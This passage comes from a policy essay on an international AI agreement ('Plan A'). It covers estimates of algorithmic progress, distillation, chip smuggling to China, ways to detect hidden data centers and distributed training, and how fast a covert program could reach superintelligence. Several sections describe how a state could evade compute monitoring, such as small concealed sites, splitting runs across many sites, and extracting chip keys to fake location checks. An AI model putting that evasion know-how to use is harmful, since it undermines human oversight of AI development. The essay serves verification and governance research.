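These figures may be too long because they assume the outsider never gets another chip, or too short because they assume its methods keep improving at the full rate while the project makes no progress.

### How researchers measure the rate

The best-known estimate of g is about 3. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analyzed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using their scores at predicting text from Wikipedia and another standard collection. They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error, L, to its number of parameters, N, and the amount of text it trained on, D:

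L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods make a model behave as if N and D were larger, by a factor that grows exponentially with the publication date, and then found the growth rates that best fit the scores. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the reductions in N and D multiply. If better methods doubled both the effective size of models and the effective amount of text every 16 months, the compute needed would halve every 8 months. They estimated that it halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

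The study covers only pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions, which have produced much of the recent progress. It also assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, acknowledges in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that correcting this assumption could make the rate as much as nine times slower.

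Newer estimates are mostly higher. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which analyzes models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, Scher found the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measured how quickly the compute required fell. The median across levels was a 16-fold drop per year, and a weighted average was 60-fold. Scher forecast a drop of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

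Such trend lines often rest on only a few models, so one odd pair can distort them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that rate held for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million. Newer models may also have been trained specifically for the tests, which would make progress look faster than it is.

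The slowest of the recent rates comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Patel and Han trained small models with different combinations of recipe and dataset, using one openly published training recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. The compute needed for a given score on ten fairly easy tests fell by a factor of 1.57 a year. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, about one two-millionth of what GPT-4 took.

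| Estimate | What it covers | g |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining | 6 |
| MIRI | Mostly pretraining, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10 |
| Patel and Han | Pretraining of small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6 |

Ho's best guess is 10, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, and he says half-jokingly that it could change from day to day. A rate this high is also hard to believe over a long period. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a g of 10 would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, although the two designs are not very different. It seems reasonable to use 10 for the next year or two and something closer to 3 for a longer pause.

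### Savings that appear only in large runs

At a g of 2.8, compute requirements would have fallen about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions responsible. They removed improvements from a small model, separately and together, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same score. The improvements they tested cut compute requirements less than 10-fold in total. Adding published estimates for other improvements, such as better data, brought the reduction to about 76-fold.

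Much of the missing reduction in compute appeared when the researchers trained larger models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest score and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If that trend continued up to the typical size of notable models in 2023, the LSTM would need about 350 times as much. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text would cut the compute needed by another factor of 3.7.

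These two changes account for 88 percent of the savings that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Developers who kept building larger models benefited far more than those who kept their models small. For tiny runs of 10^16 operations, methods may have improved only about 20-fold over the period, more slowly than hardware.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this idea, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. Suppose A rises from 10 to 100. A developer with a T of 4 stays at a capability of 16, because it lacks the compute to use the better methods. One with a T of 20 goes from 200 to 400, and one with a T of 100 goes from 1,000 to 10,000. The largest developer goes from 5 times as capable as the middle one to 25 times as capable, even though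 both have the same methods.

The formula would then underestimate costs for small outsiders, because g would shrink as the run got smaller. But a state's training run can be small compared with the frontier and still be much larger than the runs in these experiments. A cluster of 20,000 H100-equivalents could do a run about 9,000 times as large as the 2023 models that Gundlach and colleagues had in mind, so it would get the full benefit of the transformer and miss out only on methods that need even larger runs. Scale is therefore a serious obstacle for a university or a criminal group, but a much weaker one for Russia.

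The evidence for scale dependence is also thin. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that extending the results to 2023 means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach's team did not test better data themselves, and they left out everything invented after 2023. Epoch AI adds that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

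Patel and Han found that better data saved a factor of 12 between 2019 and 2025, compared with 3.7 for better models. The datasets in their experiment were public, so an outsider could download them. But the leading companies now spend billions of dollars on data they keep private, and an outsider would have to pay for its own or copy theirs.

### Cheaper access and a moving frontier

Cheaper training does not necessarily bring an outsider closer to the leader. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, which lets more developers afford a given capability, from a performance effect, which gives every developer, including the leader, more capability for the same money.

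Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on each training run, a second company spends $50 million, and g is 3 for both. The second company reaches the leader's original level after about 2.7 years. By then, each of the leader's runs is equivalent to a $20 billion run at the start, so the second company is still 20 times behind in effective spending. The leader also discovers each new ability first, including dangerous ones.

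If the leader pauses, it gives up the performance effect, but the access effect continues for everyone else. Pilz and colleagues describe a similar result when a technology reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so the best developers had little left to gain and others could catch up. A political limit on capability, like the one in Plan A, would create a similar ceiling for its members, but an outsider would have no reason to stop there.

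The outsider's g would probably fall, though, if it had been getting most of its new methods from the leader.

### How methods reach outsiders

Methods used to spread most easily through publication. OpenAI described the design, data and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think that methods now spread mainly when employees change companies, when information leaks, or when another laboratory has the same idea. A joint project could publish even less, but its large multinational staff would give spies more people to recruit.

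An outsider that steals training methods can apply them to every later model, if it has enough chips, whereas stealing a model's weights gives it only one finished model. Methods may also be easier to steal, because a researcher can remember an idea but can't memorize a model's trillion parameters.

Distillation doesn't require a spy or a former employee. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities and took about 3 percent as much compute to train. That reduction of more than 30-fold equals about three years of progress at a g of 3. The figure excludes the compute used to train the original model, which is fair for an outsider who didn't have to supply it.

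According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Anthropic cites a former researcher at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who said that Chinese laboratories use distillation to avoid investing in their own data. It also cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called the practice a "back door" that the laboratories depend on. The White House has issued a memo about distillation, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill against it.

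This is good evidence that distillation is common, though Anthropic sells the models that its competitors copy. It does not show how many months of progress the Chinese laboratories gained. Distillation alone also cannot explain the fast rates in the table, because some of those studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found rapid progress.

Distillation helps an outsider catch up but not overtake, because it does not improve the results of a larger training run. Anthropic notes that the outsider also needs some compute of its own to distill effectively. A joint project that kept its best models to itself to prevent distillation would give up revenue and many of the benefits of AI.

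### A new method that needs little compute

All these estimates assume that progress continues roughly as before. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that the main bottleneck to AGI is researchers who experiment with small models and publish the results. Once they find the right method, he expects that tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence from scratch. If he is right, a joint project that controlled every large data center could still face tens of thousands of rivals.

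The human brain is a reason to take seriously the possibility that catching up could get much cheaper. By a common estimate, the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the rated speed of one H100 chip, and it learns from far less text than a language model does.

Supporters of Plan A have two replies. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the plan, a reader who largely agreed with the plan argued that about 90 percent of progress in methods depends on scale. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) replied that sudden improvements that work with far less compute than the frontier uses have been rare, and that Plan A gives people no obvious reason to search for them much harder than they do now.

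The 90 percent figure is weaker than it sounds. It closely matches the 88 percent that Gundlach and colleagues calculated, which covers two inventions and ends in 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that their result may instead have arisen because researchers expected ever more compute and so found methods suited to large runs. Outsiders with few chips would have good reason to look for methods that suit small runs.

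The reply about rarity is stronger, since people have had decades to find such a method and have not. But the search could become much more intensive under Plan A, which would hold AI at about the level of the best human experts for years. Many copies of an expert-level model could try far more ideas than today's researchers can. The plan's monitoring might prevent this in licensed data centers, but outsiders with a good published model could run the same search.

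A breakthrough seems unlikely in any particular year, and a joint project could do little about one by hurrying. Ordinary progress is a more predictable problem for anyone who relies on counting chips. If g is 3, then in about four and a half years, 1,000 H100s running for six months will be able to train a model that needs 10^27 operations today, which is the threshold in MacAskill's draft treaty. If g is 10, this will be possible in just over two years. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if this trend continued, controlling compute would probably become impossible at some point, for example if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

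### Progress through chips or through methods

Under Plan A, the project tries to get most of its progress from larger training runs and to hold back new methods, because inspectors can count chips but new methods spread too easily to control. Larger runs may also be safer, because a very large model that reasons in readable text might perform as well as a smaller one that reasons in an unreadable internal form.

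In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson objects that Plan A would store up compute for a later race. In Plan A's scenario, the world's compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal could therefore take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, or less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

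Unused methods would also accumulate under the plan. The governments would forbid the most dangerous techniques only after companies had published them, so anyone who broke the deal could use all of them immediately. Each side might then be tempted to break the deal first, fearing that the other was about to.

Davidson's figures probably overstate the speedup. Under the square-root rule derived from Parrack's estimate, 100 times the compute would make research only 10 times as fast, and 10,000 times the compute only 100 times as fast. The year would then shrink to about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. A comment on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* also points out that some steps take a fixed amount of time. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, more chips won't speed it up. But even five weeks would leave very little time to notice and fix a safety problem.

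Plan A addresses the danger with mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each side could then destroy the other's data centers if it detected cheating. Davidson doubts that detection would be fast enough, since a cheater might need only a few days and could copy its model elsewhere before the attack. He is even less sure that a government would carry out the attack. Nuclear deterrence works when neither side attacks, but here the victim of cheating would have to attack, knowing that it would probably lose its own data centers too.

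The alternative is to stop building chips and let AI improve slowly through better methods. That would leave less compute for anyone to race with, but new methods could leak to covert programs. The project could limit the damage from leaks by choosing methods that work only in very large runs or only on its own type of chip. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer but would start with better methods, because adding data centers later is easier than persuading governments to destroy them.

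This argument is fairly convincing if the deal is likely to fail, but much less convincing if the main threat is an outsider with few chips and good spies. In Plan A's scenario, the share of the world's compute held by countries other than the United States and China also rises from about 12 percent before the deal to 45 percent by 2040. Those countries would be in the agreement by then, but if it broke down, many more of them would be able to race than when it began.

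## Estimating how large a secret program could grow before it is found

A covert program needs chips that inspectors do not know about and somewhere to run them. Chips are small and easy to move, but a large data center is hard to hide, so a government could divert many chips and still be unable to run most of them in one place. The number of hidden chips and the size of the largest hidden site therefore need separate estimates.

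Both numbers matter most in the two-power case, where each government has promised to declare its chips. In the allied case, China can build in the open, and smuggling mainly makes it harder for the project to know how much compute China has.

### How many chips a government could divert

A supplement to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* estimates that a well-run covert Chinese AI project, started one year before a deal, could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80 percent interval, so there is about a one-in-ten chance that China could acquire more. The estimate assumes that the US government carries out the plan's policies competently.

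In Plan A's story, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The low end is about the size of Colossus in March 2025, and the high end is two and a half times the size of today's largest data center. In one branch of the story, the covert program has about 500,000.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that the United States could be confident of auditing at least 98.5 percent of China's chips. That figure seems too high, because the estimate of hidden chips behind it is a share of the world's compute, and China has only about a tenth of the world's compute. A hidden stock of 1.4 percent of the world's compute would equal about 14 percent of China's total.

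China would have its own reason to worry about a secret American program, because the United States has about seven times as much compute. If each government hid the same percentage of its chips, the American program would be about seven times as large.

### What smuggling shows

American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of these numbers. The earlier median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and corresponds to about 466,000 chips, many of them newer models. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates 452,000 H100-equivalents.

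Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways. The first used indictments and news reports about chips leaving legal supply chains, and gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second used the number of sellers in China and the size of their deals, and gave 700,000. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, though both estimates rely on some of the same cases.

The weakest input is the share of smuggling that anyone notices. Epoch AI assumes 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. At 25 percent there are three unknown smuggled chips for every known one, compared with one for every four at 80 percent.

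Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 alone, or 2.4 percent of the world's stock at the end of the year. That is well above Plan A's range, but Plan A counts only chips that China could get without leaving clear evidence, and public allegations already cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Even if investigators and reporters had noticed half of the 2025 total, the other half would be 1.2 percent of the world's compute, close to the top of Plan A's range. Staying in the lower part of that range would therefore require much better enforcement than the United States managed in 2025.

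Most of the evidence comes from a few large cases. Prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Nobody has shown that the other 50,000 went to China, but Nvidia could not find them even though it had made the chips and knew who had imported them.

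C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million, which would buy fewer than a thousand H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case. These records are therefore useful for identifying routes but of very little use for estimating the total number of smuggled chips.

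ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips now in Chinese hands at $10 billion. At the Supermicro prices, this would be about 560,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's median. But smuggled chips can sell for up to twice the manufacturer's price, and at that price the number would be nearer 280,000.

Most of this evidence concerns businesses, which reporters can find because they advertise to customers. A state program would have less need to advertise. *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia* (Ilie, 2026) describes a secret campaign by China's spy agency to help Chinese companies obtain advanced chips and to gather intelligence about AI. If that report is right, past cases may be a poor guide to how often investigators would notice a government program.

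These estimates omit some chips because their buyers may not have smuggled them. FDD (2026), a think tank in Washington, describes an enforcement gap that let Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries buy controlled chips. It is unclear how many they bought, but orders to Southeast Asia, where many of the subsidiaries are, have surged. The Commerce Department has allowed companies that bought such equipment without a license to keep using it for now.

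The smuggling figures show how many chips can escape American records, but not all of those chips would go to a covert program. Selling them is legal inside China, and many probably run in ordinary commercial data centers. If China joined a two-power project, a covert program would get only the chips that Beijing chose not to declare.

### How large a single site could be

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that outsiders could detect most sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents if nobody was trying to hide them. Detection gets much harder below that size. It also concludes that a government might be able to hide a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

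Cooling equipment is the main clue to a hidden data center. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, and removing the heat usually requires cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them looks odd in a satellite image. Smaller sites are harder to spot, because the cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 fits inside a shipping container.

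The 10,000 figure comes from one piece of open research, in which Joshua Clymer built a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are far too few to establish a firm limit. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and a determined government may be able to hide larger ones.

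Whether a site of 10,000 chips matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Proposed strict limits on training range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The table uses the earlier assumption that each H100-equivalent performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Could outsiders find it? | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Unlikely | 29 days | 80 years |
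| 10,000 | Mostly, unless concealed | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Probably, even if concealed | 7 hours | Under 10 months |

A limit of 10^27, as in MacAskill's draft treaty, is therefore fairly easy to police by looking for large sites. A limit of 10^24 is harder to police this way, because a site too small to find could exceed it in a month. The project would also have to keep lowering its limit as training methods improved. At the rates discussed earlier, the limit would have to fall from 10^27 to 10^24 in a little over six years if methods improved threefold a year, or in three years if they improved tenfold a year.

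### Counting chips instead of searching for buildings

Researchers working from public sources have traced far more AI chips to their owners than to the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located sites housing 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, but had traced 78 percent of the chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. When inspectors know only who owns a chip, they can ask the owner where it is.

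Much of the remaining 22 percent is probably traceable too. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that tracing it would leave about a million chips, or 5 percent of the total, unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, but it works better as a bound on all hidden chips together, because a single site with a million chips would need about a gigawatt of power and would be among the most conspicuous in the world.

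*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends relying mainly on chip tracking. Hidden data centers may be hard to detect, and several can work together as one, so even a good search for large buildings could miss an important program. Chip production is much more concentrated. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC does nearly all the most advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. Inspectors at a few factories could record each new chip and follow it to a licensed data center.

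This would work for small sites as well as large ones. Governments would also have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began, because no new chips could be added to the hidden stock. A secret factory could break the system, but advanced chip factories are so large and complex that Koopmanschap and Barten consider a hidden one infeasible for now.

However, factory records are reliable only when customers are properly checked. IFP, another Washington think tank, reports that Huawei used shell companies to buy over two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, from TSMC, which did not know where they were going. In a two-power project, American inspectors would also need access to China's own chip factories. *How to Catch a GPU* does not consider how the two governments would check each other's enforcement, which may be the hardest part.

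Electricity records can narrow a search for secret data centers but are not enough to complete it. One estimate puts the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, which inspectors could plausibly check individually. But between 10,000 and 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts, the power that 100 H100-equivalents need. Steady power use day and night doesn't prove that a site is a data center, because other businesses have the same pattern, including 137 known cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, which average 75 megawatts each. Utilities would also have to share their records, and a government running a covert program would not let them.

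### Checking that a chip has stayed where it should be

After inspectors have recorded a chip, they need to know if someone moves it. They could visit the data center, count the chips and install cameras. This requires no new technology, but each government would have to let the other's inspectors into its most valuable buildings.

Servers in known places could also check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Delaying the reply can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. A few servers in different places can therefore confirm that a chip is roughly where its owner says. The check gives only a general location, which governments may find easier to accept than a visit.

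Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key. The whole system depends on protecting that key, because anyone who extracted it could make another device answer in the chip's place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that current chips probably need better protection against tampering. Existing chips would also need a second processor alongside them, so location checks would be most useful for chips not yet made, and they would not help find a chip that was never on the list.

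### People who might talk

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images less robust than any of these and use them only as a supplement. The technical layers still need years of research, so an agreement that began soon would have to rely heavily on the other three.

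A large program is hard to keep secret because it involves many people. Suppose each insider has a 0.5 percent chance of exposing the program in a given year. With 100 insiders, the chance that at least one does so is 39 percent, and with 1,000 it is over 99 percent. These numbers are only illustrative. Insiders influence each other, and a government that chooses them carefully and threatens their families could greatly reduce the chance of exposure. Baker and colleagues therefore call the effectiveness of whistleblower programs unclear.

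Rewards could encourage whistleblowers to report a secret program. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in penalties and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers who report a covert AI program, along with their whole family.

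Intelligence agencies could also watch the people most likely to be involved. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, which is few enough for agencies to notice some of those who change jobs or stop publishing. Watching researchers will become less useful as AI systems take over more of their work.

Hardware searches are almost useless for finding small-scale research. Scher cites a finding that developers created about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s. No known method could find every cluster of that size. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret program would need more chips to test its methods properly, which would make it easier to detect.

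Interviews might catch inconsistencies, but investigators have no reliable way to tell whether someone is lying. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for their staff, even though scientists have not established that the tests work for screening. Plan A expresses great confidence that no covert program remains in its story by 2040, partly because it expects lie detection to improve greatly. A project that started sooner could not count on such an improvement.

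If any of these methods raises a suspicion, inspectors need the right to visit the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. A government may hesitate to demand an inspection if its suspicion could be wrong, or if the other state would demand one in return.

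Disagreement over inspections has blocked an arms agreement before. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive nuclear test ban differed only in the number of on-site inspections allowed each year. Washington wanted seven, and Moscow offered three. That summer they settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from a distance. A two-power AI project might make a similar compromise and regulate only sites that each side could find without the other's help.

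### Training across many small sites

Searching for large buildings works only if a large training run needs one. In distributed training, computers in several places each work on part of the data and combine their results over a network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of sites with about 5,000 chips each. Twenty such sites would have about 100,000 chips, but each would be too small for satellites to detect reliably.

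Using more sites also gives inspectors more chances to find one. If they had a 5 percent chance of finding each of the 20 sites in a year, they would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one, and that one might lead them to the others. At 1 percent per site, the chance of finding at least one would be 18 percent. The danger from splitting up a program therefore depends on how quickly sites become harder to find as they shrink, which nobody has measured well.

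Very small sites seem less threatening. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* notes that the largest successful decentralized training run so far reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on phones and computers would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's supply.

These figures describe what people have done while they were free to use big data centers. If an agreement banned large runs, governments and companies would have a much stronger reason to improve distributed training. Scher suggests that an agreement might therefore have to restrict research on it.

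MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines the problem under a much stricter treaty, in which owners must register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Under the original draft, an evader could avoid registration by spreading chips over many sites below that threshold. MIRI simulated such training by extrapolating from published experiments to untested scales. It then proposed that owners also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In the simulation, this extra rule nearly doubled the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model, and the evader needed five times as many sites.

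An evader would then need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit all of them. MIRI concludes that such an operation would be very unlikely to stay secret. This conclusion is convincing for a treaty with such a low threshold, provided the simulation is roughly right. It is much less reassuring for a project that leaves sites of a few thousand chips unmonitored, because an evader would then need only dozens of sites.

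### Why the starting date matters

The number of hidden chips depends on how long chips leak before the agreement begins. The table starts from Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents and a world total of 20 million at the end of 2025. It assumes the world total grows steadily to Plan A's 200 million by the end of 2028. The last three columns show the number of chips outside American records, and their share of the world's compute, if smuggling stopped after 2025, continued at 480,000 a year, or grew as fast as the world's stock.

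| Agreement starts at the end of | World total | Smuggling stopped | Smuggling steady | Smuggling grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 0.66 million (3.3%) | 0.66 million (3.3%) | 0.66 million (3.3%) |
| 2026 | 43 million | 0.66 million (1.5%) | 1.1 million (2.6%) | 1.4 million (3.3%) |
| 2027 | 93 million | 0.66 million (0.7%) | 1.6 million (1.7%) | 3.1 million (3.3%) |
| 2028 | 200 million | 0.66 million (0.3%) | 2.1 million (1.1%) | 6.6 million (3.3%) |

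With steady smuggling, the hidden share falls by two-thirds in three years while the number of hidden chips more than triples. A later start therefore looks better for the project's compute relative to a covert program's, but worse for the risk that the program can train a dangerous model at all. Better methods add to that risk because they let the same chips do more each year. The program would also begin with more capable AI to help with its research, which is why one Plan A author considers covert programs much more worrying if a deal starts late.

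Plan A's range for the start of 2029 includes the first two outcomes but not the third. Plan A assumes only one year of deliberate diversion, whereas the table counts everything that has leaked since 2024. China could add some of that older stock to whatever it diverted in the final year.

Negotiations would also give each government time to prepare. According to IFP, American plans to restrict exports of high-bandwidth memory leaked nearly six months before the rule took effect in December 2024, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. Talks between the United States and China would probably last longer than six months and would be much harder to keep secret.

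Governments could limit the stock of unrecorded chips by starting to record chips before they agree on anything else. The United States could require sellers to report where each new chip goes, and IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without other countries' cooperation. If tracking began at the end of 2026 and worked perfectly, the unrecorded stock in the steady case would stay at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. By the end of 2028 that would be about 0.6 percent of the world's compute, even if the two governments signed a deal only then.

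## Estimating how fast a secret program could advance

One branch of the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* follows a covert Chinese program with about 500,000 H100-equivalent chips. In this scenario, the world has about 200 million such chips at the start of 2029 and uses half of them for AI research. The covert program builds AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field in about 2043, and superintelligence in about 2044. In the plan's main story, the open effort has superintelligence from 2040.

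Some readers found this estimated pace far too slow. The deal takes full effect in early 2030, and superintelligence arrives in 2031 in the plan's racing scenario, so the covert program seems to start only a year away from superintelligence. One reader asked why that year of work would take more than ten, especially when companies must publish almost everything they learn.

The authors replied that compute drives progress and that a covert program would have very little of it. They agreed that leaked methods could help such a program, and cited this as a main reason to improve AI through larger training runs. The AI Futures Project admits that its team had different intuitions about covert programs and is still very uncertain.

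### A year's work with few chips

Simple arithmetic supports the reply fairly well. If half the world's 200 million chips do AI research, the covert program has 1/200 as much research compute. By the earlier square-root rule, derived from Parrack's figures, it works about 1/14 as fast (√200 ≈ 14). A year of work would then take it about 14 years, which gives a date of early 2044.

But the rule comes from Parrack's guess that 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times faster, and this calculation extrapolates it to a ratio of 200 to 1. If 3.5 times the compute made research only 1.5 times faster, the covert program would be about 6 times slower, and if it made research 2.5 times faster, about 48 times slower. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a mathematical test of Plan A, also uses a square root, but as an assumption.

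The available data do not settle how easily research labor can replace compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this using data from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Labor replaces compute easily in one version of its model, but hardly at all in another that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. If the second version is right, a covert program could be far more than 14 times slower.

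A program short of chips could try the workarounds suggested in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026): more efficient experiments, better predictions from small experiments, and approaches that need less compute. The paper also warns that past improvements in methods came while compute was growing quickly, and may have depended on that growth. A covert program with a fixed stock of chips might therefore improve its methods more slowly than companies have so far.

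A secret program's speed also depends on how much compute it has hidden. The table shows how long a program would take to do one year of the world's AI research, assuming speed is proportional to compute raised to a power a. The smallest and largest stocks in the table are the ends of Plan A's range for how much compute China could divert. Setting a to 0.7 matches the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast.

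| Hidden H100-equivalents | Years if a = 0.3 | Years if a = 0.5 | Years if a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 6 | 22 | 78 |
| 500,000 | 5 | 14 | 41 |
| 1.5 million | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| 2.8 million | 3 | 6 | 12 |

Plan A gives a median estimate of 1.5 million hidden chips, three times the number in its covert branch, but notes that the median does not allow for later detection. Under the square-root rule, a secret program with that many chips would reach superintelligence in about 2038, two years before the open effort.

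Astral Codex Ten reports that if China hid 1.5 percent of its own compute, its program would need "somewhere north of a decade". If China has a tenth of the world's chips, the hidden share would be 300,000 chips, and the square-root rule gives about 18 years. But at the top of Plan A's range, China could hide 2.8 million chips, and the rule gives six years, so a decade isn't a safe deadline for the open project.

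The calculation also treats all the world's research chips as if they belonged to one team. In a race, the winning company would have had only some of them. If it had a fifth of them, the covert program's disadvantage would be 40 to 1, and the program would need about six years to do what that company could have done in one.

On the other hand, the company's compute would have kept growing. In Gan's model it doubles every six months, so a year of racing involves as much research as 17 months at the starting level. A program with a fixed stock of compute, at the original 200 to 1 disadvantage, would need about 20 years to do that much research. The amount of work remaining at the start is also uncertain. When it released the plan, the AI Futures Project wrote that superintelligence would otherwise have come in 2030. If only six months of work remained when the deal took effect, the program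 would need seven years by the simple rule.

The readers' objection fails logically, because a tiny program can easily take more than ten years to do a year's work. But the paper's date is one estimate in a very wide range, and under some reasonable assumptions, the covert program is ahead of the open one.

### Leaks and theft

The 14-year figure leaves out help from the open effort. Suppose leaked methods make the program's chips more useful each year, so that its research speed grows at a rate k. If it starts S times slower than the open effort would have been, it finishes one year's work after t years, where:

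t = ln(1 + kS) / k

If leaks double the usefulness of a secret program's chips every year, its speed grows by a factor of 1.41 a year under the square-root rule, so k is about 0.35. With an S of 14, the program finishes in about five years. If its chips become only 1.2 times as useful each year, it needs about nine years. Even a modest leak could therefore bring superintelligence forward to before 2040.

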